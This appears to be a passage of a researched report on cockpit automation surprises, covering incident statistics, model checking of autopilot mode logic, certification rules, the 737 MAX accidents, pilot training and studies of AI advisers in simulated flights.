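Automation surprises are infrequent for any one pilot, but an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have them on about nine flights a day if both pilots were always surprised together, and on about 18 if they never were.

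Many of these surprises are minor. One pilot in the survey described entering a new approach into the flight management system while already flying an approach, which can make the aircraft turn back toward the starting point. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. In 90% of the events, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one event damaged an aircraft. If a pilot has three surprises a year and 10% of them are more serious, the pilot should have one worth reporting about every three years.

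People forget small events, so counts based on memory tend to be too low. But the pilots chose whether to answer, and those with a memorable event to report may have been more likely to do so, which would make the estimate too high. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The estimate is still of the same order of magnitude as the one from the cockpit observers, although one measures surprise and the other confusion.

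An average also hides the difference between new and experienced pilots. The Working Group cites a 2011 Boeing survey in which 61% of pilots reported repeated difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft type. Most said they needed three to 12 months of airline flying to become comfortable with it. Pilots who have recently changed aircraft are probably surprised more than three times a year, although these survey figures measure difficulty rather than surprise.

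### Why counts of incident reports mislead

Incident reports alone can't show how often automation surprises pilots, because we don't know how many flights the reports came from or how many surprises on those flights went unreported. Trippe and Mauro retrieved 558 US reports from 2012 that mentioned automation, and 234 of them (42%) described a surprise. That percentage is a share of reports about automation, not of flights. If the number of reports doubled, pilots might be having more surprises, flying more or reporting more.

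Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake when a controller has already seen it. When an aircraft went off course in the reports Trippe and Mauro analyzed, a controller noticed before the crew in 63% of cases. Such events may therefore be overrepresented compared with surprises that no one outside the cockpit noticed.

Changes in airspace can also affect the count, so a rise in the annual total does not necessarily mean that pilots have become worse at using their automation. Almost 60% of the incident reports that the Working Group read involved an aircraft straying to one side of its route, and these reports peaked around the end of 2005. At that time, crews were having trouble following new departure routes at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth that relied on the flight management system. The airports withdrew the routes to fix the problems, and the number of reports fell.

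We also can't predict serious accidents by treating incidents as smaller versions of them. About 60% of the incident reports involved a mistake with the flight management computer, often in entering a route, while more than 60% of the accidents involved poor manual handling, such as the wrong response to a stall. Reducing data entry errors would prevent many incidents but might do much less to prevent fatal crashes.

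### Are pilots becoming more dependent on automation?

In about a quarter of the accidents it reviewed, the Working Group found overconfidence in the automation. This overconfidence can lead to automation dependency, which means accepting what the automation does without adequately checking that it is what was wanted.

If later accident reports mentioned dependency more often, that could be because investigators had become more likely to look for it and write about it, not because pilots had become more dependent.

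The panel saw this kind of inconsistency in its own material. Investigation agencies covered different topics, as did reports from the same agency, and the topics often reflected what interested people at the time. If a report does not mention a problem, the investigators may have ruled it out or never considered it. The labels given to errors also change. When a pilot on an older airliner tuned the wrong radio beacon and the autopilot followed it, people called this a navigation error, though today they might well call it an automation error.

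Even if the share of accidents involving dependency really did rise, flying could still become safer in this respect. The invented figures below show how:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10 million | 20 million |
| All accidents | 40 | 20 |
| Accidents involving dependency | 8 | 10 |
| Share involving dependency | 20% | 50% |
| All accidents per million flights | 4 | 1 |
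| Dependency accidents per million flights | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The share of dependency accidents more than doubles, and their number also rises. But a passenger in the later period is less likely to be in one, because the number of flights has grown faster. The share rises because the rate of other accidents has fallen even more.

A problem's share of accidents can double while accidents involving it become rarer per flight, as long as the overall accident rate falls by more than half. A selection of accident reports cannot show whether the rate has fallen that much, because it does not include the number of flights.

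### Has automation made flying safer?

Flying became much safer as automation spread. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, one of the two bodies that set up the Working Group, set out in 1998 to cut the fatality rate of US commercial aviation by 80% by 2007, and it reported a cut of 83%. In 2013 the Working Group described the accident rate as the lowest ever and gave a significant part of the credit to autopilots, autothrottles and flight management systems, which fly more precisely than people do and reduce the crew's workload.

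Automatic warnings have probably prevented some of the worst accidents. The panel credits terrain warning systems and approaches with vertical guidance with greatly reducing the risk of crews flying a working aircraft into the ground, as happened at Strasbourg. Envelope protection has also helped. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines after hitting birds in January 2009, its captain ditched it in the Hudson River. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the people on board their best chance of survival and that the aircraft's protection against stalling had helped.

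Automation's share of the overall improvement is much harder to estimate, because over the same period engines became more reliable, simulators improved and airlines trained crews to work together better. A warning to climb is also quite different from an autopilot that flies for hours while pilots watch, so the success of such warnings does not prove the value of autopilots.

Accident statistics also leave out the accidents that people prevented. The cockpit observers recorded an equipment malfunction on about 20% of ordinary flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned and programmed it. Pilots dealt with nearly all of this without an accident. Investigators rarely write reports about flights that went well, including those on which an autopilot kept a tired crew on course.

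Still, there is a strong case that automation has made flying safer overall. Mode confusion and surprise are common enough that, if they often led to disaster, the accident rate could hardly have fallen as far as it did. Crews have time to recover from most surprises. In 55% of the cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how the crew recovered, the pilots did so while still using some level of automation rather than flying entirely by hand.

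## Can these problems be found and designed out before an aircraft flies?

Manufacturers usually look for confusing automation by having test pilots fly a new design in a simulator. This shows how real people react, but the pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of mode changes and button presses. Since the 1990s, some computer scientists have used a complementary method, which compares simplified models of the autopilot and the pilot in every situation the two can get into. It can find a confusing mode change in less than a second, but it cannot predict how a crew will behave under pressure, so designers have often relied on assumptions about that behavior.

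### A climb that did not stop

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of two older airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. Rushby (2002) takes an example from that study in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. A controller cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, and climbed in vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet the captain switched to a mode that holds a constant airspeed.

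Three seconds later the autopilot entered capture mode to begin levelling off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and then levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

In fact, capture had armed, but this autopilot cleared the armed setting as soon as capture mode became active. When the captain turned the wheel, capture mode ended and nothing remained to stop the climb. The only sign of this was a blank space on the annunciator where the armed mode had been.

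An analyst searching for such problems first describes the autopilot as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Rushby's version tracks only two things, the active vertical mode and whether capture is armed. It leaves out actual speeds and altitudes because only the mode changes matter here.

| Event | Effect on the autopilot |
|---|---|
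| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | That mode becomes active |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture arms, or disarms if it was armed |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | If capture is armed, capture mode becomes active and the armed setting clears |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If capture mode is active or capture is armed, altitude hold becomes active and any armed setting clears |

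The next step is to write down what a pilot might reasonably believe. Rushby's pilot thinks that the vertical mode controls how the aircraft climbs and that capture controls whether the climb has a limit. In this mental model, the capture button turns the limit on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. The model is a smaller state machine that tracks only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. It omits capture mode, but the omission is harmless as long as the pilot's expectation is correct.

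The analyst then states when the two machines agree. The pilot should expect the aircraft to level off exactly when capture is armed or capture mode is active. A program applies every event in every order, updates both machines and stops if they disagree. With four vertical modes and two yes-or-no settings, there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations to check. Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

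| Event | Active mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

In the last row the pilot expects the aircraft to level off and it will not, as happened in the simulator.

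Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by inspecting a written specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby added their repair to his model, the program found a new surprise. Pressing altitude hold partway up now disarmed capture, so a pilot who paused the climb and then resumed it would have no altitude limit. Rushby changed altitude hold to suspend capture without disarming it, but the program then found that pressing the capture button again during capture mode disarmed capture while the aircraft kept levelling off. He made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the search then found no disagreement in any of the seven combinations the system could reach.

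Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects. With an automatic search, a designer can check for these within minutes of making a change. The original problem is still relevant. In 2023, the Alice Springs crew had much the same surprise when they selected a new altitude during a descent.

### When is an interface good enough?

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who developed a similar method, set conditions for an adequate interface. They compare the machine with what a pilot can know from training and the display together. The interface is adequate for a task if none of these can occur:

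- an error state, in which the pilot's information indicates one mode and the machine is in another
- a blocking state, in which the machine can change mode in a way that the pilot's information leaves out
- an augmenting state, in which the pilot's information indicates that a mode change is available and the machine will not make it

The climb past 5,000 feet ended in an error state. At Alice Springs, the crew were in a blocking state if their training had not covered the effect of the new altitude. Mauro and colleagues described to pilots an aircraft on which setting a new altitude during capture does nothing. A pilot of that aircraft who expects the new altitude to work is in an augmenting state.

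Under these conditions, the display can leave out internal detail as long as the pilot can tell which mode is active and what the next action will do. But an annunciator that is always correct can still fail if it looks the same in two situations where pressing the same button has different results. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found a case in an autopilot then in use where the pilot could not predict what pressing a button would do.

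### What the search misses

An analyst has to supply the pilot's mental model, which can't be observed directly. Rushby suggests taking it from training material or asking human factors specialists. Questionnaires like the one by Mauro and colleagues could also help, since they show which wrong explanations pilots give.

The method also ignores how much time passes between events. In the simulated climb, the captain turned the wheel so soon after the mode change that no display could have prevented the mistake. Rushby tested one kind of human weakness by letting his model pilot forget whether capture was armed. With a light showing the armed setting, the forgetful pilot made no harmful mistakes, but only because the model pilot checked the light before every action. The eye-tracking study of 747 crews found that real pilots often do not check.

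Another difficulty is that a model with exact speeds and altitudes can have too many states to search. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, therefore combined the search with a simulation that represents events over time. In their review *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain that such methods are appealing because failures often come from hard-to-anticipate interactions between parts of a system.

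A search also covers only the failures someone has put into the model. At Amsterdam, the autothrottle's mode logic worked as Boeing had designed it, so analysts would have found the problem only if they had included a faulty altimeter. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes using language models and incident reports to suggest accidents that analysts might not think of. The method judges plausibility by which factors have occurred together before, so it may rank an unprecedented accident too low.

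Finally, the real software may differ from the model. Rushby said he did not know whether his specification matched the MD-88's autopilot. Developers can also check the aircraft's behaviour in flight. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) reports that NASA flew drones with monitoring software that gave an alert before a dangerous mode change, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The developers had a mathematical proof that the monitor's code matched its specification. This makes the monitor more trustworthy, but someone still has to decide which mode changes are dangerous.

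### What the certification rules require

Two US rules deal directly with these problems. The FAA adopted the broader one, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, in 2013. It requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, by itself and together with the rest. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to see the effects of their actions and intervene.

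The equipment must also, as far as practicable, help crews manage the mistakes that a manufacturer can reasonably expect. *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the FAA's guidance on the rule, describes the aim as reducing mistakes caused by the design and helping crews detect and manage the rest. This part of the rule covers slips like pressing the wrong button at Brisbane, but not errors of manual flying skill, reckless acts or malicious acts. EASA, the European regulator, has a rule in nearly the same words.

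The narrower rule, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, has been in its present form since 2006. Besides the disconnect buttons, warnings and mode displays described earlier, it requires designers to minimise confusion about what the autopilot and autothrottle are doing. The system must have a way to avoid speeds outside the normal range, and the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes against it. These requirements address what went wrong at Amsterdam, San Francisco and Nagoya, but all three aircraft types were in service before the FAA adopted this text.

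Neither rule defines a measure of predictability or requires a search like Rushby's. The autopilot rule requires that a malfunction not cause a hazardous deviation from the flight path, on the assumption that the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time", but it does not define that period.

### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

Assumptions like this one also matter in systems other than autopilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The new engines tended to push the nose up at steep angles of attack, and MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down. It relied on one angle of attack sensor at a time. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed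 a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS started again.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way
- this would not take exceptional skill or strength
- pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls
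- they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised

That procedure, for a "runaway stabilizer", included using two cutout switches to stop the electric trim motor and then trimming by hand. Boeing classified the hazard as "major" based on these assumptions, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for the design, procedures and training.

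Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a fault that could make MCAS move it. The test pilots felt the control column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. They did not get the other warnings that a faulty angle of attack sensor would have produced.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor wrongly reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker activated as the aircraft lifted off, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the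 Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. The captain eventually turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. Recovery was therefore possible, but the crew responded more slowly and less directly than Boeing had assumed.

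After the crash, the FAA ordered additions to the runaway stabilizer procedure describing the symptoms of a false sensor reading. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of fault shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Based on the recorded data, the trim motor seems to have been on again about 32 seconds before impact. The crew trimmed nose-up briefly, MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

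The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It did not analyse whether they should have done better, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. In its statement, the NTSB described "a gap" between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what these crews experienced.

Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, so another manufacturer could have made the same mistake. The reasoning is partly circular. If designers assume that pilots will respond correctly, they can give the hazard a lower classification, which requires less protection for pilots who respond incorrectly. Before the Amsterdam crash, Boeing had reasoned similarly about the false altimeter readings.

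### What has changed since 2019

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- Require the same of manufacturers for other US-certified airliners.
- Tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses.
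- Write those methods into the rules and guidance.
- Develop standards for systems that help crews work out which of several alerts to deal with first.
- Require such systems on airliners.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once each time they detect a steep angle, and to let pilots counter it with the column alone. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed a certification law requiring new airliner types to have an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first. But in 2022 Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

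In 2024 the FAA finished a broader revision with its final rule *System Safety Assessments*, which standardises the criteria for assessing failures across aircraft systems, including flight controls. More consistent criteria should help, but a manufacturer cannot predict from them alone how real pilots will respond.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023), an industry group, reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX accidents and made 15 of its own, on subjects including pilot response times and how far modified versions of older aircraft must meet current rules. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists two later publications: a method for predicting crew errors (December 2024) and a guide to choosing representative test pilots (December 2025). The guide matters because a manufacturer's own test pilots may recognise a failure much sooner than an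 average airline crew. Manufacturers do not have to follow either publication unless a regulator adopts it.

Regulators could also check what happens when an assumed pilot response never comes. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this with a mathematical model of a pilot and a learning system. The designers expected the pilot to give feedback after an alert about an unreliable sensor, so they added a case in which the pilot gives none. The equivalent for the MAX would have been to check what happens if the pilots do not use the cutout switches.

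In 2026 the FAA also proposed writing frequently used approvals into the airliner standards (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). This sounds more like consolidating existing practice than closing the gap the NTSB identified.

### Displays that predict the next mode

Designers who cannot simplify the automation can try to show pilots what it will do next. With an ordinary annunciator, pilots must work out when the next change will come and what the aircraft will then do. NASA researchers have tested displays that predict both, including one called "Automation Does What?". Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed such work in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* and concluded that the displays improved pilots' understanding and reduced surprise. They recommend extending the predictions to cover a whole descent.

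A display predicting their speed could have helped the Asiana crew at San Francisco, who did not notice the word HOLD. A line showing that their speed would keep falling would have been harder to misinterpret. But extra information can also hinder pilots, as it did in the US Army experiment with explanatory displays, so the most useful addition is probably a simple picture of where the aircraft is going.

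### Warning pilots before a disconnection

The autopilot rule requires a warning "following" a disconnection. Eric Geiselman, Christopher Johnson, David Buck and Timothy Patrick think this is too late. They want the autopilot to warn the pilots before it disconnects and to stay on until the pilot taking over acknowledges having control, according to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*. Geiselman compares a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up their hands and shouting "Your plane!" at a colleague. The proposal comes from an analysis of two 2009 crashes, Air France 447 and a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo.

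The case for earlier alerts is strong where trouble develops gradually. On China Airlines flight 006, an alert that the autopilot was nearing the limit of what it could correct would have given the captain time to apply rudder before he disconnected the autopilot. The Colgan aircraft had also been slowing before its stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected.

Some failures leave no time for a warning. An autopilot that has lost its speed readings, as on Air France 447, cannot safely continue as before while it waits for the pilots to respond. It would need a basic fallback, such as holding the last steady nose angle and thrust. The BEA's simulation of the flight without stick inputs suggests this could have worked. But a fallback is a new mode, so designers would have to check that pilots understood it.

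Waiting for a pilot's acknowledgement before disconnecting the autopilot could also be dangerous if the autopilot is making things worse. At Sydney in August 2026, the stall protection disconnected the autopilot, and keeping the autopilot on until a pilot pressed a button would have defeated the purpose of that protection. Waiting is therefore a good idea for gradual problems, but designers would need exceptions for sudden ones, and pilots would have to learn those exceptions too.

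### Automation that adapts to the pilot

An ordinary autopilot does the same share of the work until a pilot changes its settings. Adaptive automation adjusts its share automatically, based on signs of how the pilot is coping, such as brain activity, eye movements or performance. It might take over a task when the pilot is overloaded and give it back when the pilot has too little to do.

Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues looked for research on this published between 2014 and 2023. They retrieved 2,555 records, about half of them duplicates, and narrowed these to 133 relevant articles. Only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the other 120 were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers. The 13 studies were too different to compare directly, so the review's ten design recommendations rest partly on its authors' judgement.

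One of the studies used brain activity to predict when a pilot would fail to hear an alarm, so that the aircraft could present the information another way. The idea is attractive because the pilots of Air France 447 may not have registered their stall warning. But a prediction that works for one pilot may not work for another, and according to the review, systems using such measurements must be tuned to the individual.

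When adaptive automation takes or returns a task by itself, it makes an indirect mode change, the kind that already causes surprises. The pilot then has to keep track of both the modes and the system's estimate of the pilot's mental state. Asking for the pilot's consent first helped in the Army experiment, but it takes time and attention that an overloaded pilot may not have.

### AI advisers

Some researchers leave the controls to the pilot and use AI to give advice. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared two advisers in a simulator with 23 volunteer pilots. One was LISA, a program that used accident and incident reports to judge the state of the flight and gave short warnings without being asked. The other was a chatbot, Claude 3 Opus, which could search aircraft manuals and other aviation material but mostly waited for questions. The researchers assigned pilots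 to the two groups at random and did not tell them which system was the new one.

The pilots flew a small single-engine aircraft, fully loaded, from a mountain airport at 39 degrees Celsius. In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power, which the pilots could tell only from a gauge showing 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The right decision was to abandon the takeoff. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb above the mountains. They had two attempts.

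| | Chatbot group (11 pilots) | LISA group |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned takeoff with the weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed safely above the mountains | 36% | 100% |

Nine of the 11 pilots in the chatbot group did not use it in the second scenario. The other two asked it about flaps, and its advice was right for most training aircraft but wrong for this one. Both pilots crashed. Arnold and colleagues say the false answer reinforced a mistake that pilots were already inclined to make.

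The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The study does not give the size of the LISA group, but the 80% figure is consistent with ten pilots. If the group had ten, all seven failures in the second scenario would fall in the chatbot group by chance only about three times in 1,000.

The cause of the difference is less clear. No group flew without an adviser, so the study cannot show how much LISA helped compared with no adviser. The two systems differed in the information they had and in whether they gave warnings unprompted, and a chatbot that gave unprompted warnings might have done better. The test was also easier for LISA than real service would be, because the scenarios copied real accidents and a warning was always appropriate. An airline would want to know how often LISA raises false alarms on ordinary flights, since an unnecessary warning during takeoff can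 be dangerous.

The setting was also very different from an airliner. Each pilot flew alone on a home flight simulator and was told not to use the autopilot, and relatively few held airline licences. The results are therefore good evidence that the form of an adviser matters, but much weaker evidence about how an adviser would affect an airline crew dealing with a mode change.

Newer models are far more capable than Claude 3 Opus, which dates from 2024, but *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Models sometimes followed general knowledge of aviation where the handbook for the specific aircraft required something else. They also left out steps when they repeated the same task. A model that usually completes a checklist but occasionally skips an item is hard to supervise, because the pilot has to check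 every item.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator and aircraft documents, and reports only an initial evaluation with professional pilots. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) adjusts its guidance to the pilot's mental state. The study compared this with a baseline and with guidance that changed at random. The random condition can separate the benefit of adapting to the pilot from the benefit of varied help. However, the study used a preflight task in virtual reality, so the results provide little evidence about emergencies in the air.

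Pilots may want to talk to such systems, and speech adds its own errors. AVweb's *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* describes draft guidance from August 2026 on spoken commands that operate equipment. The FAA gives the example of a system that recognises 93% of words but carries out only 65% of commands. Those figures are what one would expect if commands were six words long and an error in any word spoiled the whole command:

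0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65

Under the draft, speech could not be the only way to control a function, and a manual control would take precedence over a spoken command. Systems that often fail to carry out commands should be limited to less critical functions.

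## Do practice and training keep pilots ready to take over?

Even with good warnings and displays, a pilot who takes over has to fly the aircraft manually, and airline pilots get little practice at that. Senior FAA officials estimate that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016), but no industry-wide data confirm the figure.

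Pilots' ability to steer by hand holds up fairly well under these conditions. They more quickly lose the thinking skills needed for manual flight, such as keeping track of their position and working out which instrument is wrong. Practice and training can help, but much of what pilots do now exercises the wrong skills or is too predictable.

### Hand-eye skills and thinking skills

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. US rules for private flying reflect this difference. A pilot who stops flying loses the right to fly on instruments after six months, but can still fly without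 passengers in good visibility for almost two years.

Airline pilots fly often, but mostly with the automation on. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this affects their skills. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a simulator for about five hours, first with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand without it. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out mistakes.

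The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well. On the approach, none of the conditions differed significantly in how often pilots strayed from the required beams, speeds and altitudes. They had the most trouble with the missed approach, when the aircraft climbs away without landing. In one of the two manual conditions, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than 10 knots.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using a chart and radio beacons on the ground. Only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading for the missed approach. They still knew how to use the equipment, since nearly all of them could tune a beacon and fly to it, but they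 lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then did not descend to it.

Casner and colleagues also turned off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
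| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their altitude |
| Pilot's heading display was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their altitude. In the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the stall warning between four and 13 times.

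The study did not test these pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot prove that their thinking skills had declined. But all 16 said they had considerable training in beacon navigation when they learned to fly, and none still practised it, which fits the pattern from 1971. The test was harsher than airline flying in some ways, because a real colleague would have spoken up and the alerting system would normally have worked.

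Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds wander. As in *Thoughts in Flight*, they asked the pilots about their thoughts, and those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in errors that the thoughts could account for:

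0.56² ≈ 0.31

That relationship is fairly strong, but it comes from 16 people. It may also have another explanation, since a distractible pilot might do badly on the day without having lost any skill.

### Does recent practice help?

The best evidence that practice matters for steering comes from a study Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann published in 2016, in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew an instrument approach by hand in a simulator, without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the radio beams marking the approach path than short-haul pilots did. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their performance better than rank did, and Haslbeck and Hörmann concluded that recent practice matters more than total experience.

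Haslbeck and Hörmann's result does not necessarily contradict the finding that hand-eye skills last, because the two studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off altitude or letting a needle reach the end of its scale. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay within those limits. Ebbatson and colleagues had described the same sort of "rustiness" in 2010. Pilots were not randomly assigned to the long-haul and short-haul fleets, so some of the gap that Haslbeck and Hörmann found may come from other differences between the two groups.

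Pilots may also overestimate the value of the practice they get. Michael Gillen tested 30 experienced US airline pilots for a study that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 2010. Most of them (80%) said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But the group's average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard.

One likely reason is that Gillen's pilots had to use basic instruments, while most hand flying on airline flights follows the flight director. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two said they turned off the flight director as well. A pilot who keeps the flight director's bars centred practises moving the controls, but the computer has already calculated how far to pitch and bank. Hours of hand flying are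 therefore a poor measure of readiness.

### Training for surprises

Practising failures in the simulator may not prepare pilots to handle them. In the 747 study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular airline training handled the three faults no better than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams found that what pilots learn from the predictable emergencies of airline training may not carry over to real flights.

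In 2018, Landman and colleagues tested whether varied, unpredictable training helps pilots deal with surprises. They had already shown that surprise makes pilots worse at recovering from a stall. Two groups of ten pilots practised dealing with control problems in a simulator, one with predictable, repetitive exercises and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. Both groups then had to apply what they had learned to a new problem that took them by surprise, and the group with the varied training did better. With only ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the experiment does not show how long it lasts.

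The order of teaching may matter too. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group heard about an overseas programme that taught pilots to manage the flight path by hand first, then with basic autopilot modes, and finally with the more automated ones, using the same tasks throughout. These pilots anticipated and recognised automation surprises better than a traditionally trained group and intervened much sooner. The working group gave no sample size or figures and acknowledged that the study had limitations, so the result justifies a proper trial but little more. Airbus adopted a similar approach for its A350, devoting the first simulator session to manual flying.

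The result has a plausible explanation. Instructors told the panel that pilots learn automation by watching things happen in a trainer, and that when they later fly by hand, they wait and react instead of thinking ahead. A pilot who has already flown a descent by hand knows roughly what pitch and thrust it should take, and can compare the autopilot with that when it does something odd.

The FAA now advises airlines to include surprises in training and testing, because many of the standard hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's real skill. It suggests a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or help from a controller. Most of the difficulty is in planning the descent and slowing down at the right time, which the Asiana crew at San Francisco got wrong. A test of only the last few miles, with the flaps and landing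 gear already extended, would not assess those skills.

The FAA also wants training exercises to continue until the aircraft lands. In an exercise on runaway stabilizer trim, for example, the crew should have to take over, diagnose the fault, run the checklists, talk to the controller and land an aircraft that is hard to fly. If the instructor stops once the pilots have completed the memorised steps, the exercise doesn't test whether they can do the rest.

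### Airline policies on automation

Some airlines tell pilots to use as much automation as possible, while others leave the choice to the crew. The Working Group noted that both policies affect what the airline has to teach. Pilots who must use the automation get little practice at flying by hand on ordinary flights, so they need more of it in the simulator. When pilots can choose, some will practise often and others hardly at all, so the airline cannot assume that everyone has kept the same skills.

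In January 2013 the FAA issued an alert encouraging airlines to promote hand flying. The Office of Inspector General later visited nine randomly selected US airlines and found that two discouraged it in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but the airline's senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, so the others could not have known whether their policies were working.

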